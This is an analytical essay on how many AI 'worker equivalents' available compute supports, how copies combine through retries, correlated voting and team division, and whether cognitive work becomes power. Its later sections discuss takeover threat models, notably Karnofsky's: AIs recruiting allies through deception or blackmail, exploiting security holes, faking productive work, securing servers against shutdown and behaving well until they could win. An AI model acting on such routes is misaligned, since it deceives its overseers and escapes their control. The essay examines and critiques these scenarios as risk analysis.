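### What makes the count rise or fall

The token method comes down to one formula:

*W* = *F* / (*c* × *d*)

*W* is the number of worker equivalents, *F* is the computation available each day for running models, *c* is the computation needed per token, and *d* is the number of tokens the model uses to do one person's daily work.

*F* grows with the supply of chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the chips' arithmetic capacity has become a poor guide to how much agent work they can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for agents' work grew nearly twice as much as capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind often used to run models.

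Li's measure is an index of how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new ones. It accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2026. A GB300 scores eight times as high as the older H200. But the index is a calculation of what the hardware could do, and a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 achieved only about half the calculated output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because Nvidia's next generation of chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

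Making more AI chips requires new factories for high-bandwidth memory and for the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor, because AI chips already use nearly all of the existing output. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging.

Cheaper inference (running a trained model) lowers *c*. Epoch AI's measurements on five tests of mathematics, science and games show that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Multiplying this rate by the growth in chips would count some of the improvement twice, because better chips are one reason prices fall. The number of copies grows that fast only if operators keep using models of the same skill. They often spend the saving on a more capable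 model instead, as the difference between 171 million frontier agents and 1.9 billion cheap ones illustrates.

Longer reasoning raises *d*, which reduces the count. An agent plans, uses tools, reads the results and tries again, and each round adds tokens. Quartz (2026) reports a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agents used a thousand times as many tokens on programming tasks as were used in ordinary questions and conversations about code. If computing power grew 3.3-fold in a year and the computation needed per token halved, but models used ten times as many tokens for the same day's work, the number of worker equivalents would fall by about a third. Companies would accept fewer workers if the extra tokens let each one do kinds of work that models had failed at before.

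An operator can also run fewer copies at higher speed. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Here too, the number depends on the human speed used for comparison. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a human thinks at 600 words a minute. At Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, the same copies would think almost 80 times as fast as a person.

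### Agents already running

Public gatherings of agents have involved far fewer agents than these capacities would allow. In January 2026, agents began posting to one another on Moltbook, a social network built for them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, estimates that tens of thousands took part, whereas most earlier demonstrations of agents working together involved tens or perhaps hundreds. Moltbook shows that many agents can be active in one place, but posting messages is different from doing a job, so the number of agents there is not a count of workers.

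Token traffic covers more of what agents do. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In August 2026 it handled 7.3 trillion tokens from agents and 1.4 trillion from people, on a seven-day average, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agents had overtaken people only in February, and their token use had grown fourteenfold since then. OpenRouter infers from patterns of use which customers are agents and puts some traffic in a mixed category, so the fivefold lead is approximate.

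More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from stored text that the model was rereading. If the 7.3 trillion is a daily average, dividing it by 240,000 gives 30 million workers, but excluding the rereading reduces that to fewer than 5 million. Many of the remaining tokens are probably new documents and program output that the agents read, rather than text they wrote. Denain and colleagues based their estimate on the tokens that GPT-5 generates, so dividing OpenRouter's total by the same number would greatly exaggerate the workforce.

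### What a worker equivalent covers

A worker equivalent is the amount of AI activity needed to do as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person. The definition applies only to work the model can do. Epoch AI's post on OpenAI says that 7 million digital workers could not take over 7 million jobs, because people do many tasks at which current systems fail however much computing they use.

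Most jobs mix the two kinds of task. Suppose that accountants spend 70% of their time on tasks that a model can do. A thousand worker equivalents could do that part of the work for about 1,400 accountants, but they could not fully replace any of them, because people would still have to do the other 30%.

Failed attempts also reduce the number of worker equivalents. If a model succeeds on half of its attempts, and recognising the successes takes no effort, each finished task uses twice as many tokens and the number halves. If people have to check every result, the time they spend reduces it further. This time is easy to overlook when attempts are cheap. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for a programming task that took an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. Half an hour of checking by the same engineer would cost $25 to $50, more than the model even at $10 an attempt.

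Some writers define a digital worker more strictly. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reserves the term "digital employee" for a system that can take a rough request, break it into tasks and work eight hours a day until it has finished, as a human employee would. It contrasts such systems with tools that spend most of their time waiting for a person's next command.

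Current models may not meet even one employer's standard for such a role. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, none met the standard that it sets for its employees. One research institute's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model could fall short of that standard while doing a large part of the work well. But Li and Bye's 171 million is the number of sessions that the hardware could run, and adding more chips would not make those sessions equivalent to employees if the model lacks the skills for the job.

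## What many copies add up to

Even if every copy were as good as a competent employee, what they could achieve together would depend on how their work combines, not just on how many there are. A million copies might only do what one copy does, a million times over, or they might do things that no single copy or person could. If someone can recognise a correct answer, only one copy needs to find it. If nobody can, the copies have to vote, and voting won't correct any mistakes they share. They can also divide up a large project, but this helps only if the parts can be done separately and then fitted together.

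### When one success is enough

If each of *k* independent attempts has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This chance is the same whether one fast copy makes the attempts in turn or many copies make them at once. If *p* is zero, even a million copies will fail.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured this effect on models that are now old. One of its tests, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real faults in published software, and a program checks each repair. A DeepSeek model repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt at each. Several attempts by a weak model could also be cheaper than one by a strong model. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while GPT-4o repaired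 24% with single attempts for $39.

The gain from repeated attempts is usually much smaller than the formula gives for the average success rate. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, succeeded in 0.02% of its attempts at a set of programming-contest problems. With that chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 attempts at each. It solved only 7.1%, because it had a fair chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. The eight models in the Pythia family solved none of these problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

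Brown and colleagues also tested what happens when no program can pick out the correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B found the correct answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when the researchers had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that rated the answers, the same increase in attempts raised the score at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

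### When copies have to vote

Voting works very well if the voters make unrelated mistakes. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* votes has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, whereas the average of *n* independent votes would have variance *v*/*n*. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is therefore:

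*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that any number of copies counts as at most 1/ρ independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between copies. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies count as 1.8 independent votes and 1,000 copies as 2.0.

The effective number can still be a poor guide to how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a case in which it understates the majority's accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 voters, each right 60% of the time, all copy a single vote half the time and vote independently the other half. The correlation is 0.5, so they count as two votes. But the majority is right 60% of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't, so it is right about 80% of the time overall.

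With a different pattern of errors, voting gives no gain even at the same correlation. Suppose each voter is right 88% of the time on three-fifths of the questions, and 18% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Individual accuracy is again 60%, and the correlation is about 0.5. A majority vote among many such voters is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one, so it scores 60%, the same as one voter. Copies of one model are closer to this second case, because the same questions mislead all of them. This also explains why voting hardly improved Llama's score in mathematics.

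### Do different models make different mistakes?

Operators who use models from several companies to avoid shared mistakes may still get them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

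Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on this and two similar tests, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, the comparison favours people because a majority of them determined the correct answers, so a mistake that most people share would not be counted as a mistake.

Shared errors are also common on tests of knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on one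 of these they all chose the same option.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, and better models will do so more often. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, but it could not easily explain results on tasks without a key. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. Kohli describes similar findings by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who call the effect an "artificial hivemind".

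Letting the agents discuss their answers can reduce variety further. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 agents answer a question separately and then revise their answers twice. On arithmetic word problems, 30 agents that saw only their own earlier answers gave the equivalent of about six different answers per question. When they saw one another's answers, this fell to 1.8. Discussion added very little accuracy. Agents that reconsidered alone improved by up to 18 percentage points, and agents that discussed their answers scored within three points of them. Only teams that mixed different models avoided the limit on variety. Most of the experiments used small models, so stronger ones might gain more from discussion.

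### Dividing a task

The agents can divide a larger task among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of up to four agents with single agents that had the same total computing budget. It covered nine models, six kinds of task and four ways of organising a team. In some teams a lead agent assigned the work, in others the agents discussed it as equals, and some combined these two approaches. In the fourth kind, the agents worked separately and another agent combined their results.

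| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, from worst to best organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, and they average −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

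Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The averages in the table fit this only roughly, since one kind of team did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks and most did no better at typed commands. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites two other studies with similar results. One found that the advantage of teams shrank as models improved. In the other, single agents did at least as well as teams on questions requiring several steps of reasoning when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

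These comparisons show whether a team is a good way to use a fixed amount of computing power. The argument against the human benchmark concerns how much more an operator can achieve in the same time by adding computing power to run extra copies.

### A thousand agents on one program

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested this in *Agensh* with up to 1,024 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies had six hours, without internet access, to write a program that behaved like an existing one, and were scored on the percentage of tests the new program passed. The researchers chose the five hardest of 200 such tasks, including reproducing a video converter and a program that simulates molecules.

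The team had no manager. Each agent read a shared record of the others' findings, claimed a task, did it and tested the result. It then merged its work into the common version and started again. All the agents had the same instructions apart from an identification number.

Averaged across the five tasks, one agent scored 19.3%, eight agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. Only the task involving pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, was run with 1,024 agents. The score on that task rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The last eightfold increase in agents added about four points, and the full thousandfold increase removed about a third of the failures.

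The larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, while eight agents didn't reach that level until the 90-minute check. Using sixteen times as many agents cut the time by about two-thirds.

Returns diminish partly because agents have to communicate. Eight agents form 28 pairs, but 1,024 form more than 500,000, too many for every agent to keep all the others informed. A shared record avoids most of these conversations, but the agents still have to read it and resolve conflicts between their changes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that on smaller software projects, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct teams of agents, found that the time saved depended on how the lead agent divided the work rather than on how many agents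 ran at once.

### What copies have that human teams lack

An operator can copy a model without the recruitment and training that each new employee requires. The operator can even copy an agent in the middle of a job, along with all the text it has read and written, so the copy starts with the same information about the project as the original. A new human colleague might need weeks to learn as much.

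Copies may also have fewer conflicts of interest than human employees. People in a firm compete for promotion, protect their departments, resign and sometimes report their employer to the authorities. Copies of a model start with the same dispositions, so if one is inclined to cooperate on a task, the others probably are too. But an operator can give them opposing instructions, and copies that have read different things may pursue different goals.

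The main disadvantage of copies is still their lack of variety, although they can acquire some differences as they work. In Zhan and colleagues' teams, some agents became specialists in merging the others' work, and agents chose reviewers with relevant experience. On one task, several agents approved a change, then withdrew their approval when another agent found a case in which it failed. That case was concrete proof, but no test settles a question of judgement, so gaps that all the copies share are harder to expose there.

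Developers could train models on more varied material, but Rodriguez Louro and Rodger warn in The Conversation that the supply of human writing is running short. They argue that if models learn from other models' output instead, their errors and simplifications could grow.

### Are firms and states already superintelligent?

If a large group of ordinary minds can be superintelligent, perhaps companies and governments already are. No one person could design and build an airliner, and nobody at an aircraft maker understands every part of one. A large organisation also has experts in more fields than any person could master. People have lived with such organisations for centuries, so a machine equivalent might seem less alarming.

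Yudkowsky replies that organisations don't gain quality by adding members. A firm with ten thousand mathematicians can work on more problems than a firm with ten, but somebody still has to think of each proof. A 1999 chess game shows how little numbers can add. Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. The team lost even though it had expert advisers and played far better than its average member would have.

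Yudkowsky's point is strongest for problems that someone has to hold in mind as a whole. It is weaker for an airliner, which thousands of people can produce by solving separate problems, though none of them could do it alone. Firms still fall short of Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, because in any single field they are usually about as good as the best people they employ, and they often decide more slowly than one person would. His collective superintelligence would by definition far outperform existing organisations, so the example of firms cannot show that there is nothing to fear from it.

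A group of copies would avoid some of a firm's limits, because it could work at the model's speed and each copy could have expert knowledge of many fields. Some costs would still grow with the group's size. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying groups of agents as economists study firms, by comparing what each extra member adds with what it costs.

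### Three hundred million new employees

One objection to Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is that nobody would know what to do with so many knowledge workers. The head of a trading firm who suddenly had a million new staff would have to invent jobs for them, decide who reports to whom and stop them from getting in one another's way. If each manager led ten others, 300 million workers would need nine levels of management. Much of what they produced would also have to wait for factories, trials, regulators and customers.

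Copies could manage one another, and companies would probably have years to learn from smaller groups. Scientific research may divide more easily than most office work, because many teams can pursue separate questions. But the evidence doesn't extend nearly far enough to settle this. Karnofsky's number of copies is about 300,000 times the size of the largest team in Zhan and colleagues' study, which was already gaining little from each additional agent.

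The objection is much weaker against the claim that AI systems could take over. If the copies set out to seize power, they would not need to find useful work for all 300 million. A few thousand that found a way to break into important computer systems might matter more than the rest, which could still help by trying many approaches at once.

### Difference in kind or in degree

A group can do more work than any one of its members, which is a difference of degree. The difference would be one of kind if the group could do something that no member could do in any amount of time.

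Identical copies have little prospect of that. A single copy with good notes could in principle make each attempt, cast each vote, and write and then review each piece of the program, one after another. The 1,024 agents that worked on pandoc for six hours put in 6,144 hours in total, which would have taken one copy 256 days. Nobody has checked whether one copy would have done as well. It might have done worse by losing track of its notes, or better by avoiding the conflicts between agents. Either way, the extra copies only add working time. A million copies of a human-level model would therefore be something like Bostrom's speed superintelligence, but only on work that divides well.

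Step 4 of the argument requires only this. An attacker who finds a flaw in a bank's computers tonight has an advantage over a defender who would have found it in 256 days, even if the two are equally clever. But more copies will not make a plan possible if it requires an idea the model cannot come up with, and if the copies cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, a million of them may confidently choose the bad one.

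A group of different models, or of models and people, could do better than a group of copies because one member may know what the others don't, as in a human team. Kohli's results suggest that today's models are too similar to gain much from one another on questions of judgement, though that could change if developers trained them in more varied ways.

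## From cognitive work to power

A million copies of a competent worker can do a great deal of work but may still be unable to make anyone do what they want. Step 5 of the argument is that enough cognitive work lets a system change the world as it intends, even when people resist. The most familiar defence of this step compares people with gorillas.

### The gorilla analogy

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do. Nick Bostrom used this example in a 2015 radio interview. He attributed human power over other animals to intelligence, and concluded that machines more intelligent than people could also be very powerful relative to us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem".

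The essayist Brock (2026) objects in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the comparison never identifies which capacities produce dominance. He thinks it gives listeners a picture of helplessness and lets them slide from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing". Anyone who uses the analogy still has to explain what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

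The analogy shows that physical strength doesn't guarantee safety. But people differ from gorillas in language, hands, cooperation and numbers as well as in intelligence, and a single example isn't enough to separate these causes. The timing is also evidence against a simple link between intelligence and power. People with brains much like ours have existed for well over 100,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they posed little threat to gorillas as a species. Human numbers and technology have changed far more over that period than human brains have.

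### Inherited knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that humans owe their dominance mainly to cultural evolution, in which each generation copies the skills of the one before, adds a few improvements and passes them on. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but they did not know the steps that made it safe, and they weakened and died while eating plenty of it. The Yandruwandha had inherited the method for preparing it, so they did not have to be cleverer than the explorers to eat it safely.

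Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human-level intelligence by itself achieves almost nothing. Grace compares two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, struggles all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from the banks, shops and messages that let him deal with strangers.

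She applies this to weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo what a whole society can build.

This evidence also supports the opposing view, because a language model learns from a large part of what people have written down and so starts with much of the inherited knowledge that Alice lacked. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from this knowledge and at coordinating. They may lack the knowledge that people pass on by demonstration, or that engineers have built into a factory without writing it down. But an AI system that controlled a factory could use it without understanding it, as a human owner can.

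But access to the inheritance depends on other people. Bob needs a job, a bank account and legal rights to pay for his drinks. Someone twice as clever as Bob might earn a larger share of the available technology, but she would not get technology twice as good. If an AI system's earnings go to its owner, as Grace expects, the system can do valuable work for years without gaining power from those earnings.

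### Outnumbering people

One genius can add little to what a society already has, but a population the size of a country might build up resources of its own. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post imagines a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, and about AI systems in the same position. His case that AI systems could win has five premises:

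1. The systems can do roughly any intellectual work that a person can do remotely.
2. They rival the human population in number.
3. They want to take power from people.
4. They coordinate with one another, including across companies.
5. They obtain property and servers that people cannot shut down.

Karnofsky supports the second premise partly with his estimate of several hundred million copies. He assumes the third and fourth, because the post is about whether an attack could succeed, not why one might happen. The fifth matters most to the outcome, since people could otherwise switch off the servers.

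He suggests several ways the systems could get such property. They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment after a takeover. These allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see ordinary human property. Systems on a company's servers could also exploit security holes and fake the signs of profitable work while doing something else. From a secure base, they could earn money, buy more hardware, develop weapons and build factories. They would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people do before a revolution. Once the base had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

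The second and fifth premises are hard to satisfy together. At Karnofsky's running cost, one H100 chip could run about ten copies, so 300 million copies would need 30 million H100s. That is about twice the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026, and most such chips sit in large data centres that their owners can switch off. A hidden base with 10,000 chips would run about 100,000 copies, enough to match the workforce of a large company but not to form a rival civilisation. More efficient models would allow more copies to run both in the hidden base and in the data centres. But to reach its full size, the population would have to stay on its owners' hardware and deceive them, or persuade people to protect the data centres openly.

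Many people object that companies and governments will all have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AI systems sided with one another against people, because the total numbers on each side would then decide the outcome. His reply assumes that the systems would coordinate, which the objection questions. Copies of one model might well do so, but systems from rival companies would have to find a common interest and agree on a plan without alerting anyone who reads their messages. If half of all AI systems worked faithfully for their users, the attackers would no longer outnumber the defenders.

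Karnofsky thinks that keeping AI systems scarce would not necessarily make people safer, because a single system that escaped into a world with few others could copy itself with little competition for server space.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and able to think faster than we do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might be hostile. If it followed instructions, terrorists might use its people to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment, concentrate wealth or change the world too quickly for others to adapt.

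Amodei's geniuses are smarter than the best people, while Karnofsky's argument assumes only human-level skills. Fifty million is less than 1% of the world's population, so the geniuses' greater ability and speed have to make up for their smaller number. Amodei also assumes that the copies can use every tool available to a person working online, order materials, direct people, and all work together when necessary.

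Calling the AI systems a "country" also assumes that they already have many of the resources that step 5 has to explain. A country has territory, police, a treasury and usually an army, whereas a data centre has an owner, depends on a power supply that other people control, and has no legal right to keep what it earns.

The assumption matters much more if AI systems act for themselves than if people misuse them. A dictator who controls the data centre may already have an army and money, and so need AI only for cognitive work. AI systems acting for themselves would first have to obtain such resources.

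Amodei considers AI systems' lack of bodies the best counterargument to his claim that they could take over the world. He replies that they could control existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. He also points out that people already do many things for others they have never met. This last point is a good reply for errands, since anyone with money can hire a courier online, but it is weaker for a long campaign in which thousands of people would have to keep working after learning what their client wanted.

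### People and their tools

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for tracking power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, but people have gained enough power to alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they write, modern people are "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. If technology limits human ability more than biology does, better technology, including AI, raises the limit.

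Like Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the unaided person as the standard for judging machines. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. They write that in the few tasks that require superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

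Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide the limits on human performance into three kinds, each with an example. Chess has computational limits, which faster calculation can overcome. Writing has intrinsic limits, and medical research is limited by current knowledge. If most tasks have limits of the last two kinds, much more thinking will often produce only a small advantage.

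In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI would lead to disaster in two steps. Increasing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They write that people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep capable systems from becoming powerful, and so try to align powerful systems with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

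They think ordinary business practice already helps with this. A system has to work reliably where mistakes matter less before an organisation lets it make important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. In their 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

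Separating power from capability makes the discussion clearer, but saying that an AI system's power is limited is different from saying that it should be. For example, a bank's payment limit restrains an AI system only while the bank keeps the limit in place, and the bank may have reasons to raise it.

### Slow people and delegated decisions

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that people with AI come out ahead "by construction", because every improvement in the AI system also counts as an improvement in the pair, even if the person contributes nothing. It gives the example of chess, where Garry Kasparov, after losing to Deep Blue, promoted games in which people and computers played as a team. For years he argued that such teams beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person had become useless.

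Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and they attribute this to speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters with the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% until the program AlphaFold raised it to around 90%. The earlier methods also used computers, so the example shows one tool beating others rather than a machine beating unaided people. It is still evidence against the idea that experts with existing tools are usually close to the limit of what is possible.

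One could test whether the person still contributes to a particular job by comparing how well a person and an AI system do together when the person exercises judgement and when the person accepts every suggestion. If the results are the same, the person still has authority over the work but no longer improves it.

Employers would then be tempted to remove the person from the process, especially since a faster system spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that where a person must approve every action, usually either the person approves actions without properly checking them or the organisation loses to a less careful competitor. They propose forms of control that do not require a person at every step.

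An AI system can also gain power without seizing anything. A manager who accepts nearly all of a system's recommendations has in effect handed over the decisions, although she can still refuse. Refusing becomes hard if the employees who once did the work leave and nobody is left who can do it without the system. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Narayanan expects AI to take over most decisions from an executive like Apple's Tim Cook, though it acknowledges that this may misread him. The post also notes that brain work replaced muscle work after the Industrial Revolution, and raises the question of what is left for people when machines do the brain work.

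Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of four companies, has the best safety record and has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that the market worked less well for social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. A system that slowly takes over a company's decisions looks more like social media, because a gradual loss of judgement isn't visible in the way a crash is.

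In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Neither figure measures how much people have handed over to AI, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion and then makes up her own mind has kept the decision. Measuring the system's influence would require knowing how often its answer changes what she does.

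A larger gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that they leave military AI out of their analysis. Their evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly and carefully comes mainly from hospitals, courts, cars and offices, so it provides little information about the organisations with the most physical force. Alexander names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the adopters that matter most, and notes that the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

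### How much does being cleverer help?

Grace doubts that greater intelligence reliably outweighs other advantages. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. An AI system may also have little money, few allies and no reputation for honesty.

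These figures compare individuals who each have one body and one working day, so they don't show what someone could do with a hundred thousand copies of herself. Powerful people can also use other people's intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that they hire physicists. A head of government needs them to build a bomb, whatever his own IQ. This suggests that great power often requires intelligence, but that most of the benefit may go to the employer. In the case of AI, that would be the system's owner.

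Grace also doubts that an AI agent would have a large advantage over a person with an equally good tool. People who can multiply quickly in their heads may save money when shopping, but they don't make much better mortgage decisions, because anyone can take a minute to use a calculator. An independent agent gains most when there are many small decisions and no time to consult anyone, such as when defending a computer network during an attack, where losing could be serious.

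Lack of trust is another disadvantage for AI systems. Employers who cannot tell what a system's aims are have reason to prefer people or simpler software, even when the system does the work equally well. But a large saving can outweigh considerable distrust, and for some programming tasks a model costs a small fraction of what an engineer does. Employers will choose the AI system despite their distrust more often when a bad decision would harm others rather than them.

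Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Grace gives the example of forks, which even a very clever designer could hardly make more useful. She answers that contests are different, because a party needs only to do better than its opponent. An AI lawyer might win every case against human lawyers, but if both sides had one, the results might be much the same as before.

Whether a system would want to take over may depend on how much effort it would take. Grace notes that conquering the universe would be an absurdly inefficient way for her to find good romance, and the same is true of most goals people have. This might not hold for a system that could take over easily, but nobody has shown how easy it would have to be. A system might also come into conflict with people over something much smaller than the world, such as more computing power or protection from being switched off.

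Grace points out that even a large AI workforce might devote only a tiny share of its effort to gaining power, since most of the AIs would be doing the jobs their owners gave them. In a human population, that share changes slowly because people differ. But if the AIs are copies of one model, whatever leads one to seek power could affect most of them at once. The share could therefore stay near zero for years and then rise very quickly.

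Grace's broadest objection is that the same argument would show that corporations are about to destroy humanity. They pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, they can do far more than any individual, and they seek power, yet people mostly keep them in check. One important difference is that a corporation needs employees, who can constrain it by refusing orders, talking to journalists or going on strike. A company that replaced them with obedient AI systems would escape that constraint, whether its aims came from its owners or from the systems themselves.

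### Chess with missing pieces

Grace separates two claims about how power grows. The first is that whoever has more control now will have an even greater share of it later. The second is that the cleverer party will gain ground even if its opponent starts with more resources. Chess offers a way to measure the second effect, because a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces.

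In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the amateur player titotal estimates his own rating at about 1100 and that of the program Stockfish 14 at 3549. He calculates from the 2,449-point difference that he would win an even game about once in 1.3 million attempts. He then asks how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before he could beat it. He could obviously win if the program had only its king and three pawns, so some number must be enough. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* concludes from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

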